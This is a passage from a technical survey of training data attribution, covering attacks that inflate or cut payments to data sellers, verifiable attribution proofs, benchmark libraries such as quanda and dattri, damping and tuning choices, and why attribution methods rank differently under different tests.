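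The usual accuracy tests assume that nobody has manipulated the data or the training. A method could predict the outputs of retrained models perfectly and still be easy to manipulate, if a small change to an example greatly increases its real effect on the model. Paying every data seller the same amount would remove the incentive to alter data, but the payments would not reflect how much each seller's data contributed. Evaluators therefore have to measure accuracy and resistance to manipulation separately.

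### Sellers who alter their data

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, studied a developer who regularly updates a model with new data. For each test query, the developer pays a fixed sum for each of the 100 highest-scored training examples. If $A$ is the set of examples from one seller and $V$ is the set of test queries, that seller's share of the payments is

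$$c(A)=\frac{1}{100\,|V|}\sum_{v\in V}\big|A\cap\mathrm{Top}_{100}(v)\big|.$$

The seller may make small changes to real images or text but leaves the labels alone. The other sellers' data, the model's weights, the test queries and the scores all stay hidden. In the Shadow Attack, the seller knows what kind of data and training procedure the developer uses, and trains similar models to find changes that should raise the scores. The Outlier Attack requires only the ability to query an earlier version of the model, and makes that model less confident about the seller's examples. The table shows the seller's share of the payments before and after each attack:

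| Task | Attribution method | Shadow Attack | Outlier Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | Influence functions | 0.98% → 4.77% | 0.98% → 6.31% |
| MNIST, convolutional network | TRAK | 1.12% → 4.67% | 1.12% → 6.68% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | TRAK | 0.95% → 2.13% | 0.95% → 1.76% |
| Small digit images, small network | Data Shapley | 1.52% → 4.35% | 1.12% → 2.18% |
| Shakespeare, small language model | TRAK | not tested | 0.35% → 0.92% |

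Wang and colleagues summarise these results as inflation of at least 200% for the Shadow Attack and 185% to 643% for the Outlier Attack. The percentages are the new share divided by the old one, so 643% means the seller earns about 6.4 times as much. However, the Shadow Attack reached only 161% on CIFAR-10 with a larger training set, which is below the stated minimum of 200%.

As a control, Wang and colleagues made random changes of a similar size to the images. The seller's share barely changed on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 it rose from 0.95% to 1.25%, an increase more than a third as large as the Outlier Attack's. Some of the attack's gain may therefore come from noise between training runs, or from disturbing the images in any way.

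The Outlier Attack exploits the tendency of many methods to give high scores to examples with large gradients, which also helps them find mislabelled data. For models whose loss has a single, well-defined minimum, Wang and colleagues prove that retraining after altering one of $n$ examples changes the influence scores by an amount of order $1/n$. An altered example that scores highly on the old model should therefore also score highly on the new one. Scaling all gradients to the same length would remove the direct reward for a large gradient, but Wang and colleagues did not test a method that does this.

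### When altered data really has more influence

Better estimates of influence would not stop every attack. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi, 2025) studied a score that comes directly from retraining. An example's memorisation score is the probability that a model labels it correctly after training on it, minus the probability when it is left out of training. On CIFAR-10, unaltered images scored 0.23 on average. Altered images scored 0.43 higher when there were ten of them, but only 0.09 higher when there were 1,000.

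These high scores were accurate, because the network did need to train on the altered images to label them correctly. But an image can be hard to label without being useful for any other prediction, so paying for memorisation can reward worthless data even if the measurements are exact. A human inspector would notice that the altered images looked unnatural, but Do and colleagues reply that manual inspection doesn't scale to large datasets.

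*On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) extends the problem to federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without sharing their data. A central server scores each participant by how much its updates improve the model. With ten participants training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the lowest-ranked participant added a small amount of synthetic data, raised its share of the credit from 5.5% to 16.8%, and moved into second place. Versions of the Shadow and Outlier attacks adapted to this setting worked less well. A standard filter for unusual updates caught the manipulator in at most 2% of rounds, compared with 10% for random guessing.

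Gao and colleagues describe the attack as preserving accuracy, but with another network on CIFAR-10, the shared model's accuracy rose from 70.1% to 77.2%. The synthetic images covered classes that were rare or missing in the participant's data, so part of the extra credit may have been deserved. To separate manipulation from real contribution, an experimenter could retrain once with the unaltered data and once with the altered data, then check whether the participant's effect on the test queries grew as much as the payment did.

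### When the adversary trains the model

*Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024) assumes that a dishonest trainer can tamper with the training but not with the data or the score calculation. The trainer looks for a model that is about as accurate as the honestly trained one but gives a chosen training image more influence. The paper tests this with logistic regression on image features from a pretrained network. The trainer could move a randomly chosen image to first place in 64% of attempts on CIFAR-10, 74% on Caltech-101 and 88% on Oxford-IIIT Pet, while losing at most three percentage points of accuracy.

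The attack cannot always succeed. Yadav and colleagues prove that some datasets contain an example that does not rank first under any logistic regression model. The attack also succeeded less often when they computed the scores on test images that the trainer had not seen, especially when the goal was to rank an example first. An auditor can therefore make this attack harder by keeping the test queries secret.

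Yadav and colleagues' second application was fairness, where some developers use influence scores from a first model to reweight the training data for a second, fairer one. The researchers changed the first model's confidence without changing any of its predictions, so its accuracy stayed the same. In the second model, the gap between groups' rates of favourable predictions then widened by up to 16%.

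Checking a model's accuracy can't reveal that it was altered to manipulate influence scores, but checking its training loss can, because the altered model is no longer at the minimum that influence functions assume. Yadav and colleagues suggest checking the loss or requiring cryptographic proof of honest training. The loss check suits logistic regression better than large neural networks, which developers rarely train to a minimum. The published version of their paper, *Influence Attributions can be Systematically Altered by Model Manipulation* (2026), also uses logistic regression.

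Giving the chosen image more weight in training never moved it to first place, probably because well-learned examples have small gradients, so extra training can lower their scores. In November 2026, Keating and colleagues showed how a developer could use this effect to pay authors less without breaking the payment rules.

They trained a language model with 11 million parameters on 20 books, treating 15 as the work of authors who must be paid and five as free to use. The developer did not know which attribution method would set the payments. Further training then made the model fit the authors' books better relative to the free ones, which shifted credit towards the free books. A second language model judged which book each generated text most resembled:

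| Model | Next-token accuracy on authors' books | Texts matched to the right book | Authors' share, TRAK | Authors' share, LoGRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.1% | 67.4% | 72% | 72% |
| Milder attack | 58.0% | 79.2% | 47% | 61% |
| Stronger attack | 48.4% | 82.1% | 26% | 60% |

The stronger attack reduced the authors' payments by 62.5% under TRAK and 16.7% under LoGRA. Keating and colleagues argue that the developer kept the value of the books because the generated text still resembled them. But accuracy fell by 20 percentage points, which is a serious loss, and even the milder attack lowered it by ten. The researchers also did not retrain without the authors' books, so the experiment doesn't show whether the authors' real contribution stayed the same while their payments fell.

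### Checking scores from an untrusted party

The party that computes attribution scores may falsify them, even if nobody has tampered with the data or the model. Data owners usually lack the compute to repeat the calculation. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) therefore gives a procedure that lets a verifier with little compute check scores from a more powerful prover.

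Retraining the model on random subsets of the training data and measuring how well the scores predict the outputs may not expose manipulation. A developer who halves every score also halves the payments, but the prediction error may still look acceptable if the lowest error that additive scores can achieve is unknown. An error of 0.22 might be the best possible, or the best might be 0.022. The LDS would not detect this manipulation, since it ignores the overall scale of the scores.

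The verifier therefore has to compare the prover's error with the lowest error that any additive scores could reach:

1. The verifier sends the prover a list of random training subsets and seeds, after secretly choosing some of them for checking.
2. The prover trains a model on each subset and returns the models together with the attribution scores.
3. The verifier repeats the secretly chosen training runs and rejects the scores if any of the models don't match.
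4. The verifier uses the returned models to estimate the error of the prover's scores and the lowest possible error, and accepts the scores only if the two are close enough.

The verifier can estimate the lowest possible error without finding the best scores, by comparing outputs from pairs of overlapping subsets. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two subsets, additive effects contribute to the covariance of the outputs in proportion to $\rho$, while interactions among $k$ examples contribute in proportion to $\rho^k$, so the verifier can separate the two by measuring how the covariance changes with $\rho$.

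If both parties follow the procedure, the verifier accepts scores whose squared error is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible, with probability at least $1-\delta$. If the prover cheats, even with unlimited compute, the probability of accepting scores outside this tolerance is at most $\delta$. The verifier needs a number of training runs proportional to

$$\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

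regardless of the size of the dataset. Halving the tolerance therefore takes four times as many runs.

The guarantee covers the scores as a whole, so it offers less protection to individual data owners. If each example has an even chance of being in a subset, changing the best scores $\tau_i$ to $\tau_i'$ raises the squared error by

$$\frac14\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\tau_i'-\tau_i)^2.$$

In the earlier example, 50 photographs each raised the log-odds of "dog" by 0.1, and the effects of the other 49,950 had a standard deviation of 0.005. Halving every score raises the error by about 0.11, so a verifier with a tolerance of 0.01 would detect it. Setting the scores of three of the 50 photographs to zero raises the error by only 0.0075, so the verifier could accept the scores and leave the owners of those three without payment. Detecting a zeroed score for just one of the 50 would require a tolerance below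 0.0025, which takes about 480,000 training runs with $\delta=0.05$ and a constant of one in the formula.

An honest prover can also fail if its attribution method is inaccurate. Karchmer and colleagues acknowledge that the tolerance may need to allow for this, but a looser tolerance also makes cheating easier. The procedure takes the training set as given, so it does not detect data that a seller has altered. It also requires repeated retraining, so it can't be used on large pretrained models.

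### Reporting resistance beside accuracy

No common benchmark reports resistance to manipulation beside accuracy. One way to do so would be to report the largest gain in a seller's payment share per unit of allowed data change. If $b$ is the allowed amount of change, the measure is

$$G(b)=\max_{A'\text{ within }b\text{ of }A}\frac{c(A')-c(A)}{b}.$$

An attack gives only a lower bound on $G(b)$, because a stronger attack might gain more. An upper bound requires a mathematical guarantee.

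Li, Li and Chen (2025), in *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, come closest to providing one. They put an interval of $\pm\varepsilon L$ around each TRAK score, where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed change in the training distribution and $L$ limits how much the score can change per unit of $\varepsilon$. They tested this on a CIFAR-10 network in which only the final layer was trained on the task. With ordinary distance, $L$ was about 77 million and the intervals were too wide to guarantee the order of any pair of scores. With a distance adjusted to how much the network's features vary, $L$ was about one million and the intervals guaranteed the order of 68.7% of pairs.

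The two results allow different changes because they measure distance differently. The adjusted distance gives more weight to changes in directions where the data varies little. Outliers often lie in those directions, so a small limit on this distance may exclude the changes that an attacker would make. The intervals also rely on a linear approximation, which is less reliable for larger changes. Li and colleagues have therefore not shown that TRAK resists a seller who chooses the changes strategically.

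The choice of unit can also change which method looks most resistant. On the small digit images, Wang and colleagues tested three attribution methods against both attacks, with 30 altered images each time:

| Method | Shadow Attack: ratio | Shadow Attack: gain | Outlier Attack: ratio | Outlier Attack: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Shapley | 2.9 | 2.8 points | 1.9 | 1.1 points |
| Influence functions | 2.0 | 5.1 points | 2.4 | 2.6 points |
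| TRAK | 2.4 | 5.4 points | 2.6 | 2.5 points |

Under the Shadow Attack, Data Shapley looks the least resistant when measured by the ratio of the attacker's new share to the original share, but the most resistant when measured by percentage points gained. The ratio depends heavily on the original share, so it can be very large for a seller who starts with almost nothing. Percentage points correspond directly to the money other sellers lose.

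A benchmark could plot the gain from manipulation against the number of altered examples and the size of each change, with the attribution method's settings fixed and random changes of the same size as a control. For manipulation by the trainer, it could plot the change in payments against the loss of accuracy. The experiments of Keating and colleagues already make this possible for TRAK and LoGRA.

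## Benchmark suites, libraries and tuning

Testing an attribution method from scratch takes a lot of code and many trained models, so several groups have packaged both for reuse. *OpenDataVal* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) compares methods for data valuation, which gives each training example a single score for its worth to the model's overall performance. The other tools in the table deal with attribution for individual queries. Deng and colleagues built dattri to compare methods on small models, and *quanda* (Bareeva, Yolcu and colleagues, 2024) collects a wider range of tests. Two libraries from 2026, *Bergson* (Quirke and colleagues) and dattri-LLM (Liu and colleagues), focus on computing scores for large language models.

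| Tool | Main methods | Tests | Test data | Largest model | Ready-made material |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenDataVal | 11 valuation algorithms | Finding wrong labels and noisy inputs; removing and adding examples | Nine datasets of tables, text and images | Logistic regression in its main benchmark | Datasets, leaderboard |
| dattri | Influence functions, TracIn, TRAK, representer points | Flipped labels, leave-one-out, LDS | Images, music, text | 1.5 billion parameters | Trained models and retraining results |
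| quanda | Influence functions, TracIn, TRAK, RepSim | 11 tests, including the LDS, known causes, sanity checks and tail-patch | Images, text | GPT-2 in its ready-made benchmarks | 33 benchmarks, with 100 subset models for each LDS task |
| Bergson | MAGIC, SOURCE, EK-FAC, TrackStar | LDS; recall and MRR on invented facts | Wikipedia text, invented facts | 72 billion | Invented facts and their generator |
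| dattri-LLM | Grad-Dot, LESS, EK-FAC, AdamW-influence | Leave-one-out replay in its own evaluation | Wikipedia text | 110 billion | – |

The largest model sizes come from different experiments. Quirke and colleagues looked for the largest model that each library could handle on a machine with eight A100 chips. Bergson reached 72 billion parameters with Grad-Dot and 14 billion with EK-FAC, while dattri reached 1.5 billion and 0.77 billion. Liu and colleagues reached 110 billion with both methods on four newer H200 chips, but they compressed each layer's gradient to 4,096 numbers. Scores computed at this size may still be poor, and the largest model on which Liu and colleagues checked accuracy by retraining had 7 billion parameters.

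### Ready-made tests

Of quanda's 33 downloadable benchmarks, 24 use image classifiers, six use BERT and three use GPT-2. Several include a known cause of the model's predictions. In their 2024 comparison, Bareeva and colleagues put a yellow box on 20% of the pomegranate pictures in Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs. They checked whether each method gave those pictures the highest scores when the query also had a yellow box.

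Another of quanda's tests, top-K cardinality, detects methods that return the same few outliers for every query. It counts the different training examples that appear in the top $k$ for at least one query and divides by the largest possible number. With 100 queries and ten examples each, the maximum is 1,000, so a method that always returned the same ten would score 0.01. But a method that assigned random scores to 50,000 training examples would get about 0.99, so a high result shows only that a method avoids this fault.

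According to quanda's *Linear Datamodeling Score (LDS)* guide, a user downloads 101 models by default, one trained on all the data and 100 trained on random subsets. The user runs the subset models on the queries once and reuses the outputs for every attribution method. With the models, a researcher can also run new queries without retraining, which isn't possible with the banks of Vary and colleagues because they contain only recorded outputs. However, quanda provides only one model per subset, so training noise lowers the scores. If the noise on CIFAR-10 is as large as Vary and colleagues measured, even a perfect method would score below 0.5.

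Running several tests on the same models can reveal differences that one test would miss. In the dattri benchmark, for example, representer point selection had uneven results across tests.

### One value per example, or one per query

Data valuation starts from a utility $U$, usually the accuracy on held-out data of a model trained on a given dataset. The simplest value of a training example is the utility lost when it is missing:

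$$v_m=U(D)-U(D\setminus\{z_m\}).$$

Most of OpenDataVal's algorithms average such differences over smaller subsets of the data, as the Shapley value does.

If the utility is the average model output over a set of queries $V$ instead of accuracy, the value becomes an average of effects on individual queries:

$$v_m=\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{q\in V}\Big[f(z_q;\theta(D))-f(z_q;\theta(D\setminus\{z_m\}))\Big].$$

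Each term is a leave-one-out effect with its sign reversed. Averaging attribution scores therefore gives values, but the scores can't be recovered from the values. Suppose a training photograph of a husky raises the log-odds of the correct answer by 0.5 for a dog and lowers them by 0.5 for a wolf. Its value over these two queries is zero. A method that swapped the two effects would still compute the correct value, even though both attributions would be wrong.

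In their main experiments, Jiang and colleagues trained logistic regression on 1,000 examples. To test how well each algorithm found wrong labels, they divided the examples into two clusters by the values it assigned and predicted that those in the lower cluster were mislabelled. They scored these predictions by F1, which combines the share that are right with the share of wrong labels found. With 20% of labels flipped in data from a physics experiment, Data-OOB scored 0.65, KNN Shapley 0.53 and random values 0.29. Picking half the examples at random would be expected to score about 0.29, because it finds half the wrong labels but is right only 20% of the time.

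Data-OOB trains many models on random samples of the data and scores each example by how well the models that were not trained on it predict its label. This exposes wrong labels, but removing an example whose label is easy to predict may do little harm. When Jiang and colleagues removed the examples with the highest Data-OOB scores, accuracy often fell less than when they removed examples at random. No algorithm was best on all four tasks.

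These results don't carry over directly to attribution. Data-OOB and several other algorithms produce no score for an individual query, so they can't be tested with LDS. Logistic regression also avoids most of the difficulties that deep networks create for attribution methods. The algorithm that OpenDataVal calls "InfluenceFunction" trains 1,000 models, so its weak results are not evidence about Koh and Liang's gradient formula.

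### Settings that change the score

Most attribution methods have settings that users must choose, and the best choice can differ between models. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* measured how much these settings matter for influence functions, TracIn, TRAK and LoGRA. The experiments varied one or two settings at a time and computed the LDS from 50 retrained models on each of three tasks: handwritten digits, two classes of CIFAR-10 photographs, and Wikipedia text.

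Damping, which is added to the curvature, had one of the largest effects. For one version of influence functions, raising it from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS. Without damping, the inverse multiplies the gradient by 10,000 in a direction where the curvature is 0.0001, so a small error there can dominate the score. Damping of 0.01 reduces that multiplier to 99 but barely changes it where the curvature is 1, from 1 to 0.99.

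The best amount of damping depends on the projection size, the number of values left after compressing each gradient. Park and colleagues had found that TRAK's LDS could fall as the projection size grew, although less compression should preserve more information. TRAK uses no damping by default, and at a projection size of 8,192 it did poorly unless the damping was much higher. With well-chosen damping, larger projections gave a better LDS. A larger projection probably includes more directions with almost no curvature, which makes the inverse less stable.

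The choice of checkpoint also affects the results. Scores computed after five passes through the data had the highest LDS for the digit network but gave poor results on the photographs. For some methods, more training lowered the LDS, and the cause is unknown.

### Choosing damping without retraining

Choosing the damping by its effect on the LDS requires retrained models, which people who attribute a large model rarely have. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* proposes an indicator that needs only the original model. Let $g$ be the gradient of the query's output, $F$ a curvature matrix built from the training gradients, and $\lambda$ the damping. The indicator is

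$$\xi=\frac{t_2}{\sqrt{t_1t_3}},\qquad t_k=g^\top(F+\lambda I)^{-k}Fg.$$

Its meaning is clearer when one considers the directions of $F$ separately. In a direction with curvature $s_j$, the damped inverse multiplies the gradient by $u_j=1/(s_j+\lambda)$. If $g_j$ is the query gradient in that direction, then

$$\xi=\frac{\langle u\rangle}{\sqrt{\langle u^2\rangle}},$$

where the angle brackets denote averages weighted by $s_jg_j^2/(s_j+\lambda)$. The indicator is 1 when all the multipliers are equal, and close to 0 when a few are far larger than the rest.

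Suppose two directions have curvatures of 1 and 0.0001, and the query's squared gradient in each direction equals the curvature. The indicator is then 0.02 without damping, 0.50 with damping of 0.0014, and 0.995 with damping of 0.01.

The method computes the indicator $\xi$ for several damping values, averages it over a set of queries and picks the damping value that brings the average closest to 0.5. The underlying theory shows that more damping improves the Pearson version of the LDS as long as $\xi$ is below a second quantity. That quantity depends on retrained models, so the method replaces it with 0.5, a threshold that worked in experiments. Thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 worked about as well.

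The researchers tested the rule on six combinations of data, model and projection size, with both an influence function and TRAK. It generally gave a much higher LDS than no damping, and often came close to the best value. Setting the damping to a fixed percentile of the curvatures did not work consistently. But the rule sets only the damping, and the researchers judged it only by the LDS, so the damping it sets may be wrong for tracing facts or filtering data.

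### How unequal tuning creates a false lead

Suppose a new method and an old one both have an LDS of 0.10 with default damping and 0.30 with the best damping. If the developers tune only the new method, it will wrongly appear to be three times as good. This is a realistic risk, since damping alone changed the LDS that much for influence functions. OpenDataVal and dattri also largely kept the settings from each method's original paper, which may not suit the benchmark's data.

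Trying more settings for one method gives it a further advantage by chance. If 20 settings are equally good and their measured scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.01, the highest-scoring one will look 0.019 better than it is, on average. Scores measured on the same retrained models partly share their errors, so the real advantage would usually be smaller. Tuning and testing on separate subsets avoids this advantage.

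Benchmark developers can feasibly tune every method, because each new setting requires only new attribution scores. The sensitivity experiments took about 100 hours on four A100 chips, not counting retraining. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) tried five damping values, from 0.005 to 0.1, for every method it compared. A benchmark could report each method's best result alongside its result with settings chosen without retraining, since most users can obtain only the second.

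The version of a method that is tested can matter as much as its tuning. In their Tiny ImageNet comparison, Bareeva and colleagues ran TRAK on a single model and restricted influence functions and TracIn to the last layer. They warn that both choices reduce the quality of the scores. The comparison is therefore useful to someone with one model and little compute, but it does not show which method would do best without these restrictions.

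Speed comparisons have the same problem. Liu and colleagues report that dattri-LLM was on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competing library. For EK-FAC, however, dattri-LLM used compressed gradients, while Bergson and another library, Kronfluence, used full-size curvature matrices. When dattri-LLM and a third library, LogIX, used the same compression and batch size, dattri-LLM was 3.8 times as fast on average for EK-FAC and a simpler version of it, so compression doesn't account for its whole advantage.

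### What a comparison should report

When Quirke and colleagues reproduced MAGIC's results, they had to choose the batch size themselves because the original paper did not state it. Bergson saves the settings of each command to a file, which makes such omissions easier to avoid. A comparison of attribution methods should report at least the following:

- How many seeds the experimenter used per subset, and whether the retrained models shared the original model's seed. Seeds used to choose settings should also be separate from those used for the final score. Vary and colleagues made a similar split, keeping the retraining seeds for their reference scores apart from those for the estimates they were checking.
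- How many models each method averaged over, with its single-model score for comparison. The TRAK default in the sensitivity experiments was ten models.
- The damping for each method, the range of values tried and the data used to choose among them.
- The projection size, the layers included and the checkpoint, because the best damping can change with them.
- The compute for training extra models, tuning, and calculating and storing scores, along with the number of queries. A method that stores training gradients can reuse them for many queries, so it may be slow for one query but fast for a thousand. The timings in Liu and colleagues' accuracy tests leave out the training run itself, which matters to anyone who would have to repeat that run to use a method such as MAGIC.

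## Why methods rank differently under different tests

Attribution methods can rank differently on different tests even when training has no noise and the effects of examples are additive. In the four-example case from the earlier LDS calculation, the true effects on the output were 8, 5, 4 and 2, and Method A scored the examples 5, 6, 3 and 1. Suppose Method B scores them 7, 1, 2 and 5. Method A swaps the two most important examples and ranks the other two correctly. Method B puts the most important example first but reverses the order of the other three.

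| Test | Method A | Method B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDS over the six pairs (Spearman) | 0.71 | 0.54 | A |
| LDS over the six pairs (Pearson) | 0.77 | 0.38 | A |
| Rank correlation with the effects of single removals | 0.8 | 0.2 | A |
| Output lost on removing the top-ranked example | 5 | 8 | B |
| Output lost on removing the top two | 13 | 10 | A |
| Reciprocal rank, if example 1 is the only known cause | 0.5 | 1 | B |
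| Recall@2, if examples 1 and 2 are the known causes | 1 | 0.5 | A |

The correlations use all four scores, so they favour Method A, which orders five of the six pairs of examples correctly, compared with three for Method B. Removing one example tests only whether a method ranks the strongest example first, which Method B does. When the experimenter removes two, Method B loses its lead because its second choice is the weakest example. Method B therefore suits someone who has time to inspect only one document, but Method A is better for predicting a retrained model's output.

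A single bad score can also matter far more in one test than in another. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) points out that one outlier can ruin the LDS, because the prediction for each subset is a sum of scores. In the earlier CIFAR-10 example, 50 photographs each raised the log-odds of "dog" by 0.1, and the other 49,950 had tiny effects. Suppose a method scores every photograph exactly, except for one unimportant photograph that it scores 2.3. Its Pearson LDS falls from 1 to 0.50. But the 50 photographs it scores highest still include 49 of the 50 important ones, so removing them would lower the log-odds by 4.9 instead of 5.

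### Tests with different targets

Some tests disagree because one measures effects in a single training run and the other measures the average over seeds. If $\lambda$ is the ratio of training noise to signal, the outputs of a single run correlate with the average outputs at

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\lambda}}.$$

For the WikiText-2 models of Vary and colleagues, the median $\lambda$ was 0.39, which gives a correlation of 0.85 between one run and the average over runs. A method that predicted one run perfectly would therefore score 0.85 on the average, and a method that predicted the average perfectly would score 0.85 on that run.

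SOURCE beat influence functions on most tasks when Bae and colleagues averaged over seeds, but it fell below EK-FAC when Liu and colleagues replayed one training run of Qwen2.5-1.5B. The change of target, from an average over seeds to a single run, may explain some or all of this reversal, but the models and training recipes also differed.

The length of the training run also affects scores. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) tested MAGIC on 100-step stretches of training in a language model with 152 million parameters and found an LDS between 0.86 and 0.99, while gradient dot products from one checkpoint scored close to zero. Over a full training run of a model with 86 million parameters, MAGIC's derivatives grew too large to compute. Limiting their size made the calculation possible, but the LDS was only 0.17 to 0.22. A benchmark of short fine-tuning runs could therefore rank MAGIC far ahead but be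 a poor guide to how it would do on a long run.

In fact-tracing tests, BM25 was better than TrackStar at finding text that states a fact, but worse at finding text that teaches the model that fact. This disagreement may shrink as models improve, because Chang and colleagues found that TrackStar ranked fact-stating sentences higher for larger models and later in training.

### Redundancy and overlap

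When examples interact, the right scores for one test can be the wrong scores for another. Suppose that a model answers a question correctly if it has seen either of two documents. In a second case, it needs both. If each document has an even chance of being in a random subset, the best additive predictors are:

| | Best additive prediction | Effect of removing one document from the full data |
|---|---|---|
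| Either document is enough | $\tfrac14+\tfrac12z_1+\tfrac12z_2$ | 0 |
| Both documents are necessary | $-\tfrac14+\tfrac12z_1+\tfrac12z_2$ | −1 |

$z_1$ and $z_2$ equal 1 when the subset includes the corresponding document. In both cases, the best score for each document is one half, and these scores give a Pearson LDS of 0.82. But in a leave-one-out test, removing one document changes nothing in the first case and eliminates the effect in the second. Heidari and colleagues point out more generally that different patterns of interaction can produce the same list of individual scores, so the patterns can't be distinguished by testing the list.

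Redundancy also affected rankings on the CATT benchmark, where TRAK beat EK-FAC with one document per fact but did far worse than EK-FAC with 50.

Overlap in wording or labels gives some methods an advantage that has nothing to do with training. BM25 had the best results on FTRACE but the lowest recall on two of the three models in *DATE-LM*, where word overlap helps less. According to Yu and colleagues, earlier benchmarks could not explain such conflicts because they differed in training text, queries and task all at once. Shared labels have a similar effect for images. Singla and colleagues' similarity ranking flipped more predictions than TRAK, but it considered only candidates from the query's class.

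### Noise and tuning

A method's own noise can lower its rank. This may be why TRAK beat BM25 in the FTRACE removal experiment when Park and colleagues averaged TRAK over ten models, but lost to BM25 when Yu and colleagues ran it on one.

Noise from retraining rarely changes which method leads on a single query, but it lowers correlations more on some queries than on others, which can reverse the order of the averages. Suppose there are two queries, with noise ratios $\lambda$ of 0.2 and 15, and that the experimenter trains five models per subset:

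| | True correlation, quiet query | True correlation, noisy query | True average | Measured average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method C | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Method D | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

Method C is better on average, but its advantage is on the noisy query, where the measured correlation is only half the true one. The measured scores therefore rank the methods in the wrong order. Vary and colleagues' noise correction adjusts each query separately, so it would restore the right order if the noise estimates were accurate.

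Tuning can reverse the ranking of two versions of the same method. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* found that TRAK with larger projections outperformed TRAK with smaller ones only with better damping. A benchmark that ran both versions at the default setting could therefore rank the wrong one higher.

### How far methods agree with one another

Two methods can rank most training examples differently without one performing much better than the other, as Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*. They fine-tuned BERT on two tasks: judging whether a film review is positive (SST-2) and how one sentence relates to another (MNLI). Gradient-based rankings were very similar with and without a curvature term, but they correlated only modestly with similarity-based rankings.

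They then removed the top 50 or 500 training examples for each of 50 test inputs and retrained. The table shows how far the probability of the original prediction fell on average. The influence functions used only the network's last layer:

| Ranking | SST-2, 50 removed | SST-2, 500 removed | MNLI, 50 removed | MNLI, 500 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.028 | 0.021 | 0.039 | 0.029 |
| RepSim, by distance | 0.028 | **0.540** | 0.102 | 0.266 |
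| RepSim, by dot product | 0.059 | 0.513 | **0.106** | 0.273 |
| Representer points | **0.114** | 0.490 | 0.002 | 0.230 |
| Influence functions | 0.054 | 0.526 | 0.042 | 0.407 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.058 | 0.516 | 0.022 | **0.446** |
| Grad-Cos | 0.082 | 0.528 | 0.030 | 0.279 |

Each column has a different best method. On MNLI, Grad-Dot did worse than random removal when 50 examples were removed, but better than every other method when 500 were. On SST-2, RepSim by distance did about as well as random removal with 50 examples and ranked first with 500. The results of random removal varied by about 0.02, so the small gaps in the SST-2 column for 500 removals are weak evidence that one method is better than another. They do show that removing examples according to modestly correlated rankings can have almost the same effect on the model.

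Another test by Pezeshkpour and colleagues produced a different ranking. It used cases where the model wrongly judged that one sentence follows from another because the two share many words. For these cases, a method should find training pairs that also share many words. In each method's top ten examples, word overlap averaged 0.57 for RepSim by distance, 0.56 for Grad-Cos and 0.44 for Grad-Dot, compared with 0.40 for random examples. Grad-Dot, the best method for large removals on MNLI, was therefore little better than chance at finding the cause of these errors.

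In November 2026, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, published a much larger comparison. They studied twelve methods from four families: gradients, the model's internal states, text encoders separate from the model, and word overlap. They fine-tuned seven language models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on five datasets covering general instructions, mathematics, code, reading comprehension and fact tracing. For each of the 35 resulting models, they compared the methods on 1,000 random documents in three ways:

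- **Whole-ranking correlation** compares two methods' scores for all the documents, mainly by Spearman correlation or Kendall's $\tau$. Another version gives more weight to the top of the ranking.
- **Similarity of representations** compares how two methods see the relations between documents. For each method, let $K$ be the table of similarities between all pairs of documents, after centring. The measure is $\langle K_1,K_2\rangle/(\lVert K_1\rVert\,\lVert K_2\rVert)$, which is 1 when the two tables have the same pattern and 0 when they have nothing in common.
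- **Prediction of pairwise order** tests whether one method's scores reveal which of two documents another method ranks higher. For each query, Schoenegger and Roth drew 2,000 random pairs, fitted a logistic regression to 80% of them and measured its accuracy on the rest. Guessing gives 0.5.

Methods agreed mostly with others in their own family. Pairwise accuracy was consistently above 0.75 only within families, with some exceptions. For example, two gradient methods, one with the optimiser's rescaling and one with a curvature correction, reached only 0.56 on general instructions. Across families, only pairs of a word-overlap method and a text encoder exceeded 0.65. Whole-ranking correlations between gradient methods and text encoders were negligible, and correlations in general were considerably lower than in the 2021 study.

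These patterns did not depend much on the model or task. Schoenegger and Roth arranged the methods in a tree according to how well they agreed, then compared the trees from different models and tasks. Trees built with the same measure had an average correlation of 0.71 to 0.80, depending on the measure. Trees built with different kinds of measure correlated only weakly, at about 0.02 to 0.30.

A reading of the top five neighbours of selected documents showed that BM25 often matched the repeated wording of prompt templates. Gradients, internal states and text encoders sometimes grouped refusals of unsafe requests with unrelated answers about a model's knowledge cutoff.

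### Why dissimilar methods can perform alike

Schoenegger and Roth suggest that methods from different families do equally well in applications because they agree on which of two documents matters more, even though their overall rankings differ. They present this as a hypothesis, since they didn't test the methods in any application, and their measurements give it little support.

The order of its pairs fully determines a ranking, and Kendall's $\tau$ measures agreement on exactly those pairs, so strong agreement on random pairs implies a high $\tau$. The two measures can differ here mainly because the logistic regression fits a separate weight for each query, and the weight can be negative. If one method reverses 80% of another's pairs, the regression learns to flip its predictions and is right 80% of the time. Its accuracy on a query is therefore roughly

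$$\frac{1+|\tau|}{2}.$$

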